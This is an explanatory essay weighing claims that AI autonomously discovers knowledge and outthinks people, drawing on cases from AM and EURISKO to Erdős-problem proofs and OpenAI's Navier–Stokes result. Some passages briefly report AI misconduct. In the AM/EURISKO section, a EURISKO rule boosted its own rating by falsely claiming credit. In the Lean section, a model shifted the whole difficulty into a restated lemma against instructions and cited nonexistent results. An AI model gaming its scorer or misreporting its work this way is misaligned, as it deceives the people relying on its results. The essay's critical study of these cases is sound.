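# Whether computers create new knowledge on their own, and whether machines outthink people in every area

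## What the two claims say and how they can be tested

In machine discovery, computer programs produce new scientific or mathematical results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the field to DENDRAL, a program that a Stanford University team developed in the 1960s and 1970s to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through more cases than a person could survey. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the computer proofs of that era as brute-force search, in which people supplied the ideas and used the machine for its speed. More recently, programs built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, have settled open mathematical conjectures and proposed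 biological hypotheses that laboratory experiments then supported.

These results have led to two claims about machines. The discovery claim is that computers now find new knowledge without human direction. The superiority claim is that machines outthink people in every area. Neither claim implies the other, though it is easy to infer one from the other.

A machine can discover things while being inferior to people in almost every area. King's group built Adam, a laboratory robot, to study yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the data. King counts Adam as the first machine to discover scientific knowledge autonomously through such cycles, though it was useful only for that kind of work.

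In the reverse case, a machine can solve every problem with a known answer but adds no new knowledge. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, points out that contest problems come with a fixed syllabus, a large archive of past questions and a guarantee that a solution exists. Research problems have none of these, and a technique that solves one often fails on the next. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind, scored 93% on a set of olympiad-level proof problems but made no progress by itself on most of the research-level problems in its wider testing.

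The two claims also need different evidence. A single well-documented case would establish the weakest form of the discovery claim, leaving open how often machines make discoveries and how much people help. The superiority claim is false if people still do better in even one area, however well machines do on average. King, who expects machines to transform science, names several such areas, including physical grounding, tacit understanding of experiments, social intelligence and the ability to pick out questions that are important rather than merely tractable. This list is his judgement, and he gives no measurements to support it.

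### Models, agents and verifiers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". For any sequence of tokens the model computes

p(next token | tokens so far; θ),

a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Training on text changes θ so that the predictions improve.

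Developers usually add a stage of training by reward. The model produces many attempts at a task, some procedure scores them, and the training program shifts θ to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. This stage depends on the scores, and Wei observes in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku may take an hour to fill in and a few seconds to check. Such tasks suit training by reward because a computer can grade thousands of attempts without a person reading any of them.

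A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model together with a harness, the software that lets it act. When the model's output contains a request to search the literature or run a program, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This process then repeats. In Rethlas, an agent from Liu's group, one component writes a proof and another checks it without access to the reasoning that produced it. The loop ends only when the second component finds no critical errors or gaps. Liu reports that on a problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, running GPT-5.5, produced a correct one in 44 minutes. The comparison comes from the agent's developers and covers a few selected problems, but it suggests that some of the credit people give to a model belongs to the harness.

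A verifier is a procedure that decides whether a proposed result is correct. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank formal proof checkers as the strongest verifiers, followed by tests that a computer can run and physical experiments, then human judgement, and finally a model's opinion of its own work. They cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose makers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

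Lean is the proof checker that matters most for recent claims. It is a programming language in which definitions, statements and proofs are all code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalisation. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom test whether AI systems can settle open problems. Their checker accepts a proof only if its statement is identical to a trusted copy, it relies on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and it passes when the kernel rechecks it from scratch. These precautions stop a program from declaring the conjecture as an axiom or redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial.

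Lean cannot verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the informal one. Software translated 18 of the 68 statements in the test, and Bloom then checked each of those translations against the original problem. Critics of OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations disputed whether its formal statement matched the intended meaning.

A computer can check a formal mathematical proof without an experiment because the proof contains everything the check needs. Testing a hypothesis about a gene or a drug means culturing living cells, waiting and taking measurements. Cells vary from batch to batch, measurements can be wrong, and one outcome often fits several explanations. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts checking in mathematics and program search, which takes negligible resources, with biomedical tests, which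 are slow, expensive and only partially informative. Adam's experiments, for example, made hypotheses more or less probable, whereas Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it.

Some results are easier to check than others, and this has shaped the record of AI discovery so far. According to *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), the best-known discoveries are concentrated in fields where results can be checked easily and automatically. A run of successes in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about what machines can do in medicine.

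### What counts as new knowledge

A result is new knowledge if it is true or well supported, nobody already knew it, and it matters to someone. Newness alone is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Immanuel Kant's remark that there can be "original nonsense", which many scholars read as an early form of the standard definition of creativity as novelty together with value. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, adopted that definition in *Computer Models of Creativity*, where value may mean interest, usefulness, beauty or simplicity. Unlike knowledge, creativity in her definition does not require truth, because the definition has to cover sculptures and jet engines.

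Boden also distinguished two meanings of "new". In *Creativity in a nutshell* she calls an idea P-creative, for "psychological", if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative, for "historical", if as far as anyone knows nobody has had it before. In a 2010 essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, she gives the example of schoolchildren, who come up with ideas that are new to them but have been in textbooks for years. These ideas are P-creative, but only H-creative ones add to what humanity knows.

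In practice, the three conditions exclude many results. In December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that Bloom's website, erdosproblems.com, then listed as open. The agent returned 212 candidate answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them as right or wrong, and they found 137 fundamentally flawed. Of the 63 that were technically correct, 50 relied on a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. Nine of the remaining 13 answers were to problems already solved in the literature; Aletheia had found a published solution in five cases and worked out its own in the other four. The last four answers appeared to be new, though two were only partial, and the team's experts judged that none amounted to a research paper by itself. Aletheia ran on a November 2025 model, so these proportions may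 not hold for its successors.

The four rediscoveries look like Boden's P-creativity, but even that is uncertain for a language model. Feng and colleagues scanned the records of Aletheia's reasoning and found no copying from the published solutions. The model might still have absorbed those solutions during training, directly or through other texts, a danger the researchers call "subconscious plagiarism".

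The third condition, significance, depends on a human audience. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) considers a machine that pursues whatever scores as interesting by its own standards, and so builds a separate "AI mathematics" that people may find dull or already know. Its theorems could all be true and still fail this condition.

### Autonomy, step by step

Autonomy is how much of a discovery happened without people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) stresses that autonomy is separate from capability. An agent may act with little supervision and still do poor work. Yet the survey finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

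Suppose Marta, a number theorist, notices a pattern in a table of sums and wonders whether it always holds. She writes the question in Lean and gives it to an agent. Nine hours later the agent returns a proof that uses a method she doesn't know, and Lean accepts it. Marta searches the literature and finds no earlier proof. After a month of study, she sees that the method also settles a problem her colleagues have worked on for years.

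| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Marta |
| Finding the method | The agent |
| Carrying it out | The agent |
| Checking | Lean, for the proof; Marta, for the meaning of the Lean statement and for novelty |
| Interpreting | Marta |

The theorem is new knowledge. Whether the machine discovered it "on its own" has no single answer, because the agent worked alone on the method and the proof but had no part in the question or its interpretation. The episode is not evidence that machines outthink people in every area, because Marta did things that nobody asked the agent to do.

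Erdős problem 728 followed a similar course in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) credits the proof to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, and describes the problem as the first from Erdős's list that an AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution known. But Erdős had posed the question, and its wording on the website was too vague to make his intention clear. People also had to search for earlier proofs and establish that a human observation had not steered the machine. Liu regards the problem as open but minor, and within reach of known methods.

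Published scales of autonomy often leave out such detail. Feng and colleagues grade results on two axes, one for the machine's share of the work and one for mathematical significance, from negligible novelty to landmark breakthrough. They class a paper on "eigenweights", certain constants in arithmetic geometry, as free of human intervention. Aletheia produced all of the paper's mathematical content, but the question came from earlier work by human mathematicians, and a human author wrote the final text. Even at the highest level of autonomy in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, the human researcher still brings the idea and outlines a plan, then verifies the result, confirms its originality and interprets it.

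A single grade for a whole project can also mislead because AI's autonomy can differ between tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper by the developers of a mathematics and search model, rates AI's autonomy in their own work on a five-level scale. AI reached level 4 in running experiments but level 2 in designing learning algorithms.

Some writers set a stricter standard. *Mathematics* (2025) would allow no human intervention, even in choosing the data, the literature and the algorithm. Marta's agent fails this test because of choices people made before it ran. *Beyond Fixed Representations* asks whether a system can create its own concepts and revise its own criteria of success, and finds no current general AI system that clearly reaches the top of its scale. A sceptic can always reply that people made the discovery and used the machine as a tool. Listing the steps that the people and the machine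 each carried out makes much of that dispute a question of fact.

### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Evidence on the two claims comes in several kinds, and each has a standard weakness.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Standard weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked results | A formal statement is true, or a construction scores as reported | No information on novelty or importance; failed attempts often go unreported |
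| Case reports | A discovery of some kind is possible | Selective reporting; unclear human share |
| Laboratory tests | A prediction holds in the physical world | Few, slow and noisy trials; people often choose what to test |
| Controlled experiments and fixed tests | How often machines succeed under known conditions | Tasks may be artificial; training data may hold the answers; results age quickly |
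| Records of use | What people actually do with AI | Incomplete entries and no comparison group |
| Theory | What follows from stated assumptions | Real machines may not fit the assumptions |
| Surveys | What experts expect | Answers depend on wording and on who replies |

Most announcements of machine discoveries are case reports, even when a computer has checked the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao listed their faults in a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom summarise. Developers announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts and the computing cost. Outsiders cannot tell how far mathematicians guided the work or how much of the answer was already in print. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody compares different models on the same problems.

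In their own test, each of five models had one try at each of 68 open conjectures, with a budget of $300 per try. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Further tries with larger budgets and varied settings raised Astra's total to five. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all attempts together cost more than $220,000. A press release that listed only the five solutions, without the number of attempts, would be accurate but would give no idea of the success rate.

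Testing on open problems reduces the risk that training data already held the answer, but the label "open" is unreliable. In their section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the Erdős Problems website had not marked as solved. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly through literature search. Judgments of novelty also vary. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists five apparently new solutions and eight known ones from the Aletheia study, while Feng and colleagues count four and nine. They describe their own classification as at best an upper bound on novelty.

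Developers also tend to judge their own systems. A Google DeepMind team both built Aletheia and graded its answers, although it consulted outside experts and published the failures along with the successes. Many projects disclose less. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new. The novelty figure is less reliable, because the survey's two coders agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

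## Discoveries that a program can score or check

### AM, EURISKO and the Robbins proof

People argued about how much credit for a machine's discovery belongs to its programmer long before language models existed. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, completed AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. AM started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and many heuristics, which are rules of thumb for what to try next and what to count as interesting. It altered its concepts to make new ones, looked for examples of them and kept those that its heuristics rated highly. It reached the natural numbers, multiplication and the primes, and it proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew all of this, but nobody had given AM these results as goals.

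Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected in *AM* that the program's techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance. Readers who cannot see what each rule contained cannot tell whether AM deserves credit for finding the natural numbers or whether its programmer had all but written them in.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown partly support the critics by attributing much of AM's success to the way Lenat had chosen to represent concepts. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by small edits to that code. Lisp is so close to mathematics that many such edits happen to produce something meaningful. For example, a Lisp function can test whether two lists are identical by comparing them item by item. If an edit removes the item comparison, the function tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is the beginning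 of the idea of number.

AM could not invent good new heuristics for the fields it opened up, so Lenat built a successor, EURISKO, to do this. Small edits to heuristics written in Lisp almost always produced useless rules, so he first had to design a new language for them. EURISKO then helped him design fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat credited about 60% of the victory to himself and 40% to the program. One of EURISKO's rules gained a very high rating by falsely adding its own name to the list of creators of other successful rules. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a success in its behaviour and a failure in its method, because nobody ran follow-up studies to explain why it worked.

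In 1996 a program answered a question that people had failed to settle for six decades. Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations are enough to produce all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the equations state that the order and grouping of "or" make no difference. The third is

not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x.

William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave the problem to EQP, a program he had written to derive new equations from old ones. After about eight days, it found a proof that the three equations are enough. Robbins had posed the question, and another mathematician, Steve Winker, had shown that deriving a simpler condition would suffice. But EQP produced the derivation, and anyone could check it line by line. The Robbins proof is therefore a much clearer example of machine discovery than the results of AM, which depended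 on that program's own ratings of what was interesting.

### Searching with a score

Like AM, Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) change programs step by step, but in these systems a language model proposes the changes and a separate program scores the results.

1. People write a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which runs a candidate program and scores what it produces.
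2. The system picks a few high-scoring programs from its store and places them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes a new program that varies or combines them.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it. The system discards programs that crash or break the rules.
5. The system stores the surviving program with its score and returns to step 2.

The method can work even if the model is wrong most of the time, because the evaluator discards its mistakes. King describes this as a division of labour in which the neural network guides the search and the symbolic part guarantees that the result is valid.

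The best-known example is the cap-set problem. Its two-dimensional version uses the nine points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, with addition modulo 3, so that 3 counts as 0. A cap set is a collection of points in which no three different points add up to (0,0). The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set because their four possible triples add up to (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). If (2,2) is added, the collection is no longer a cap set, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3. Adding any of the other four unused points also creates a zero sum. For example, (0,2) does so with (0,0) and (0,1).

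In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, far too many for anyone to try every collection. FunSearch instead evolved a short function that gave each point a priority. A fixed routine then went through the points in that order, adding each one that caused no zero sum, and the score was the size of the finished set. FunSearch reached 512 points, where the previous record was 496, and 512 was still the best known size in 2025. The result is easy to check because any two points leave only one possible third point that would complete a zero sum, so a computer needs to examine just 130,816 pairs. The check shows that the largest cap set has at least 512 points, but not that a set of 513 is impossible.

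AlphaEvolve can change much larger programs. Its most famous result concerns matrix multiplication, which computers perform constantly in graphics, simulation and AI. The textbook method for multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a shortcut for 2×2 grids which, used twice, reduces this to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) also reports that, across 54 sizes of matrix, AlphaEvolve improved the best known result in 14, equalled it in 38 and fell short in two.

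In June 2025 the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method into one that uses the same number of multiplications but needs only rational numbers. People who understood the method's structure could thus improve the machine's answer within weeks. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applied the system to the related theoretical question of how fast the work must grow as matrices become very large. AlphaEvolve rewrote an existing optimisation program, and each new version ran for about five hours before it returned a bound. Because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers, the researchers then recomputed the final bound with exact fractions and found that it held.

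A system is rewarded only for what its evaluator measures. In one problem described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every whole number n, but scored it only on perfect squares. It found the best answer for every perfect square. In some runs, it found by chance a program that worked for perfect squares without identifying the principle behind it, and that program was often not optimal for other values of n.

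Writing a good evaluator can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Specialists often left constraints that seemed obvious to them out of the first version, and noticed only when the results were wrong. The machine supplies a large part of the method in these projects, but people do much of the work of turning a question into a score.

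### Searching for a proof in Lean

Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, and a program has no way to score partial progress. A proof checker such as Lean partly makes up for this. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's system for this kind of search.

A person gives the system a theorem written in Lean, with "sorry" where the proof should be. Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder, so the rest of the file can compile. The language model replaces it with an outline of a proof, which may contain several smaller statements, each with its own "sorry". Lean then checks the file. If a step fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. If a session ends with gaps remaining, the model adds notes on what it learned, and the next session starts from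 there. The search succeeds only when no "sorry" is left.

The full version of the system has two further parts. The first is AlphaProof, an earlier program trained by reward to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean, which the model can call to fill a particular gap. The second is a way to rate unfinished proofs. A proof either compiles or fails, so a nearly finished attempt scores no higher than a hopeless one. The researchers therefore had a cheaper language model compare unfinished attempts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and turned the results into ratings like those of chess players. These ratings only decide which attempts to continue, and Lean still checks whether a proof is correct.

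Erdős problem 125 shows how the model and AlphaProof work together. Let A be the numbers whose digits in base 3 are all 0 or 1, and let B be the numbers with the same property in base 4. The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to every large limit. The model predicted that they do not and split the proof into four pieces. AlphaProof proved three of them but failed on the last, which contained most of the difficulty. The model then added two smaller steps, that some power of 3 is very close to some power of 4 and that the sums leave gaps where this happens. With these steps, AlphaProof completed the proof.

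Many attempts fail in ways that would be hard to spot in ordinary prose. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the model often moved the whole difficulty into one supporting statement that merely rephrased the theorem, even when told not to. It also relied on "established results" from the literature that did not exist. Lean does not accept either as a proof, because the unproved statement is still marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

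Other groups start with an ordinary written proof and translate it into Lean afterwards. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* distinguishes these informal systems, whose arguments human experts must check, from formal ones that write in Lean throughout. The translation can be long. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), an agent built for the task needed 8,513 lines of Lean for a paper on a single Erdős problem. Aristotle, the agent that wrote the proof of problem 728, failed on the same paper after tens of hours.

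### Success rates and costs on open problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version of AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and DeepMind staff had written in Lean. They stopped each search after 3,000 sessions. The agent proved nine statements, or 2.5%, and experts on the team checked that each statement matched the original question. The success rate was higher, at 44 of 492 or about 9%, for conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, though Adamczewski and Bloom consider the importance of those conjectures uncertain.

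Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements come from seven problems, four of which the agent unambiguously resolved. The two statements that had been open for 56 years are both parts of problem 12, which Erdős and András Sárközy posed in 1970 and whose third part is still unsolved. In two other cases, the agent first proved a version that depended on an ambiguous use of the word "density". The team corrected the wording, and the agent then proved the corrected statements. Retellings rarely include these details. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), for example, reports nine solved problems, two of them open for 56 years, and leaves out the 353 attempts.

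DeepMind gives the cost as a few hundred dollars per solved problem. This figure excludes spending on the 344 statements that the agent failed to prove, and the researchers acknowledge that finding the tractable problems was expensive. *h1* (2026), a paper on a rival agent, also counts costs only for successes. It lists the cost of solving problem 125 as undefined because all 16 of the agent's attempts ended in time-out errors.

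A much simpler agent, with no AlphaProof and no ratings, later solved the same nine problems. It cost more than the full system on the two hardest and less on most of the others. DeepMind takes this as a sign that better language models are making elaborate systems less necessary. But the researchers compared the two only on problems the full system had already solved, so nobody knows how the simple agent would have done on the rest.

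Adamczewski and Bloom's own test, FrontierMath Erdős, addresses several of these weaknesses by fixing the problems, the budget and the rules in advance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, explains in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still unsolved on his website. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

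Each attempt had a $300 budget and a 72-hour limit. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved problem 1 in the same run, but this did not count because it cost $405. Including failed attempts, each of the two solutions cost roughly $10,000.

The table shows the five problems that Astra solved when the later, less systematic attempts are counted as well.

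| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of a set of whole numbers have different sums, how large must its largest member be? | Conjecture disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if every finite part of it almost manages with two? | Conjecture disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
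| 126 | How few primes can divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers? | Conjecture proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Must a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can the maximum number of links in a network that avoids some pattern grow at any fractional power from 1 up to 2? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

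Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, but 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems produced no solutions, so the 3% rate is not its chance of solving any given problem. Astra could solve a few problems reliably, a few more needed luck or money, and most were beyond it at these budgets. Including the extra attempts, the five solutions cost more than $44,000 each.

The first problem in the table is the oldest, dating from 1931. It concerns sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Two examples are {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}, the second of which has a slightly smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for every fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof does not state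 how large n has to be.

The test probably understates what current systems can do in mathematics, because the model has to write its argument in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, the written proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. The results also went out of date quickly. By 29 October 2026, the public tally for Adamczewski and Bloom's test listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions by anyone. Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month, which the next section examines.

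### Whether an answer is new

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it cannot check whether the result has already been published. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Sawhney and Sellke had used the model to find published papers that solved those ten problems. Bloom called the announcement a misrepresentation and explained that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* describes the claim as technically true, since the model had "found" solutions by searching the literature.

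The search was useful, because old results can sit for decades in obscure journals, under different terminology, and a model that finds them saves mathematicians from proving them again. The mistake was to treat a label in a database as proof that no solution existed. Even a literature search that finds no earlier solution can't fully establish that a result is new.

In a later case, the earlier source was unexpected. An AI system produced a proof of Erdős problem 397 in January 2026, but Liu notes that the problem had appeared on a Chinese team-selection test in 2012. For problem 728, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* reports that a contributor with a strong record of finding earlier solutions searched for one and found none. This is good evidence of novelty, though its strength depends heavily on who searched.

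Even when an earlier proof exists, the machine may have found a different one. Terence Tao judged GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of Erdős problem 281 "rather different" from earlier proofs that might have influenced it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The article also describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems in which only 1 to 2% succeeded, mostly on the easier ones. Such rates are hard to interpret when they include rediscoveries. *From Solvers to Research* warns against treating Aletheia's 13 useful answers from 700 problems as a success rate, because the 13 include answers already in the literature and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

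Solutions to the FrontierMath Erdős problems are more likely to be new. Specialists have worked on most of these problems for decades, so an existing solution would probably have come to light. Still, a new theorem need not contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, and that experts may need a long time to tell such a change from a new idea. Controlled tests of originality, covered later, address this question more directly.

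### Who chooses the question and judges its importance

In nearly all of these cases, people chose the question. The one exception is a conjecture about networks, which Graffiti, a program that generates conjectures, proposed in 1996 and another program, AlphaProof Nexus, proved thirty years later. Even in that case, people decided that the conjecture was worth attempting.

Choosing what to try may be the harder part of research. In *Nature of Heuristics II*, Lenat argued that a learner without a teacher must design its own experiments, and that this is much of the difficulty. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, finds that discovering the right supporting statements is often harder than proving them. AlphaProof Nexus already does some of this. On problem 125, it came up with the idea of comparing powers of 3 and 4. But people had set the target, and finding steps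 towards it is easier than deciding which target would matter.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) notes that AI's greatest mathematical successes have come on problems posed by Paul Erdős. These problems are short to state, and many need little specialised theory. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their successes cluster in areas where Lean's library is mature and problems break into manageable pieces. Success on such problems may be weak evidence of how well AI would do in fields where researchers first have to build a new theory.

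People also have to judge whether a solution is important. Bloom used to criticise using his website to measure AI progress, because many of the solved problems were obscure and could be solved with routine methods. He now describes the solutions to three famous ones, including the problem on distances in the plane, as a watershed. Tao says in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* that the model's work on problem 1196 revealed a previously undescribed link between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes. He thought the link could matter well beyond that problem.

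Astra's five solutions are at an earlier stage. The proof of problem 548, a conjecture from 1962, is short and elegant, and Bloom could summarise it in a paragraph. While trying to understand the disproof of problem 1, he reworked it in terms he found more natural. He considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and mathematicians have yet to work out how it relates to the many earlier partial results.

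## The mathematical results OpenAI announced in autumn 2026

In September and October 2026 OpenAI announced results on far more prominent problems than most of those on Erdős's list. It published a proof about the equations of fluid motion on 8 September, a collection of 722 manuscripts on 6 October, and claims about geometry, computer science and quantum physics on 26 October. All of this work came from unreleased OpenAI models. Two of the results concern Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

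### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point and time, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force, such as stirring. The term (u·∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion in a small region. The viscosity term νΔu spreads the motion out again. The problem is to determine whether viscosity always keeps a smooth flow smooth or whether the flow can reach a singularity.

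A simpler equation shows what a finite-time singularity is. If a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y², then at time t it equals 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and it has no finite value at time 1. In a fluid, the speed would grow in this way at some place in the flow. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the equations would no longer describe a real fluid.

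The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, A to D, and a proof of any one settles it. A and B state that flows always stay smooth, while C and D state that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and a vortex spirals inward, stretching and shrinking as it speeds up. The fluid's speed becomes infinite in finite time, although its total energy stays finite.

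The hard part is keeping the force smooth. It is easy to write down a flow that becomes infinite and use the equation to work out the force it would need, but that force will normally become infinite too. OpenAI's solution needs a flow whose acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all become huge but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth. The result does not show whether a flow can break down with no force; without one, the fluid in this proof would stay at rest.

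### What people supplied and what the agents did

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they started the model on all the open ones and a few other questions. The model ran as groups of agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff gave different groups different versions of each problem. For example, some groups tried to prove that fluid flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.

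Staff also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents showed in about 50 hours that these equations can produce a singularity with no outside force. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

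The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The written proof is 166 pages long and the Lean version is 616,000 lines, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, an essay by the City University of New York mathematician Gamburd (2026).

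The agents also drew on an existing human method. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years, without AI, using an outside force to construct singularities for simpler fluid equations. The forces they used were too rough for the official problem. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) credits the two with the approach behind OpenAI's proof.

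| Step | People | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The Clay Mathematics Institute posed it; OpenAI staff chose to attempt it and moved agents to it | No part reported |
| Finding the method | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed the forced approach; staff passed ideas between groups | Found a construction with a smooth force |
| Carrying it out | Supplied the computing power | Wrote the 166-page proof |
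| Checking | Outside mathematicians compare the text with the Lean file | GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version, and Lean accepted it |
| Interpreting | Mathematicians are still working through the proof | Wrote summaries |

The agents did a very large share of the mathematics, and the problem is much more important than any that earlier systems had solved. But the case does not support the claim that computers discover things without human direction, because staff steered the search at several points. OpenAI reports no run without these interventions, so nobody outside the company can say how much they mattered.

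### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had spent about a year extending the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. They worked together privately, with help from several language models, including OpenAI's. On 7 September, the night before OpenAI's announcement, they made public a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force.

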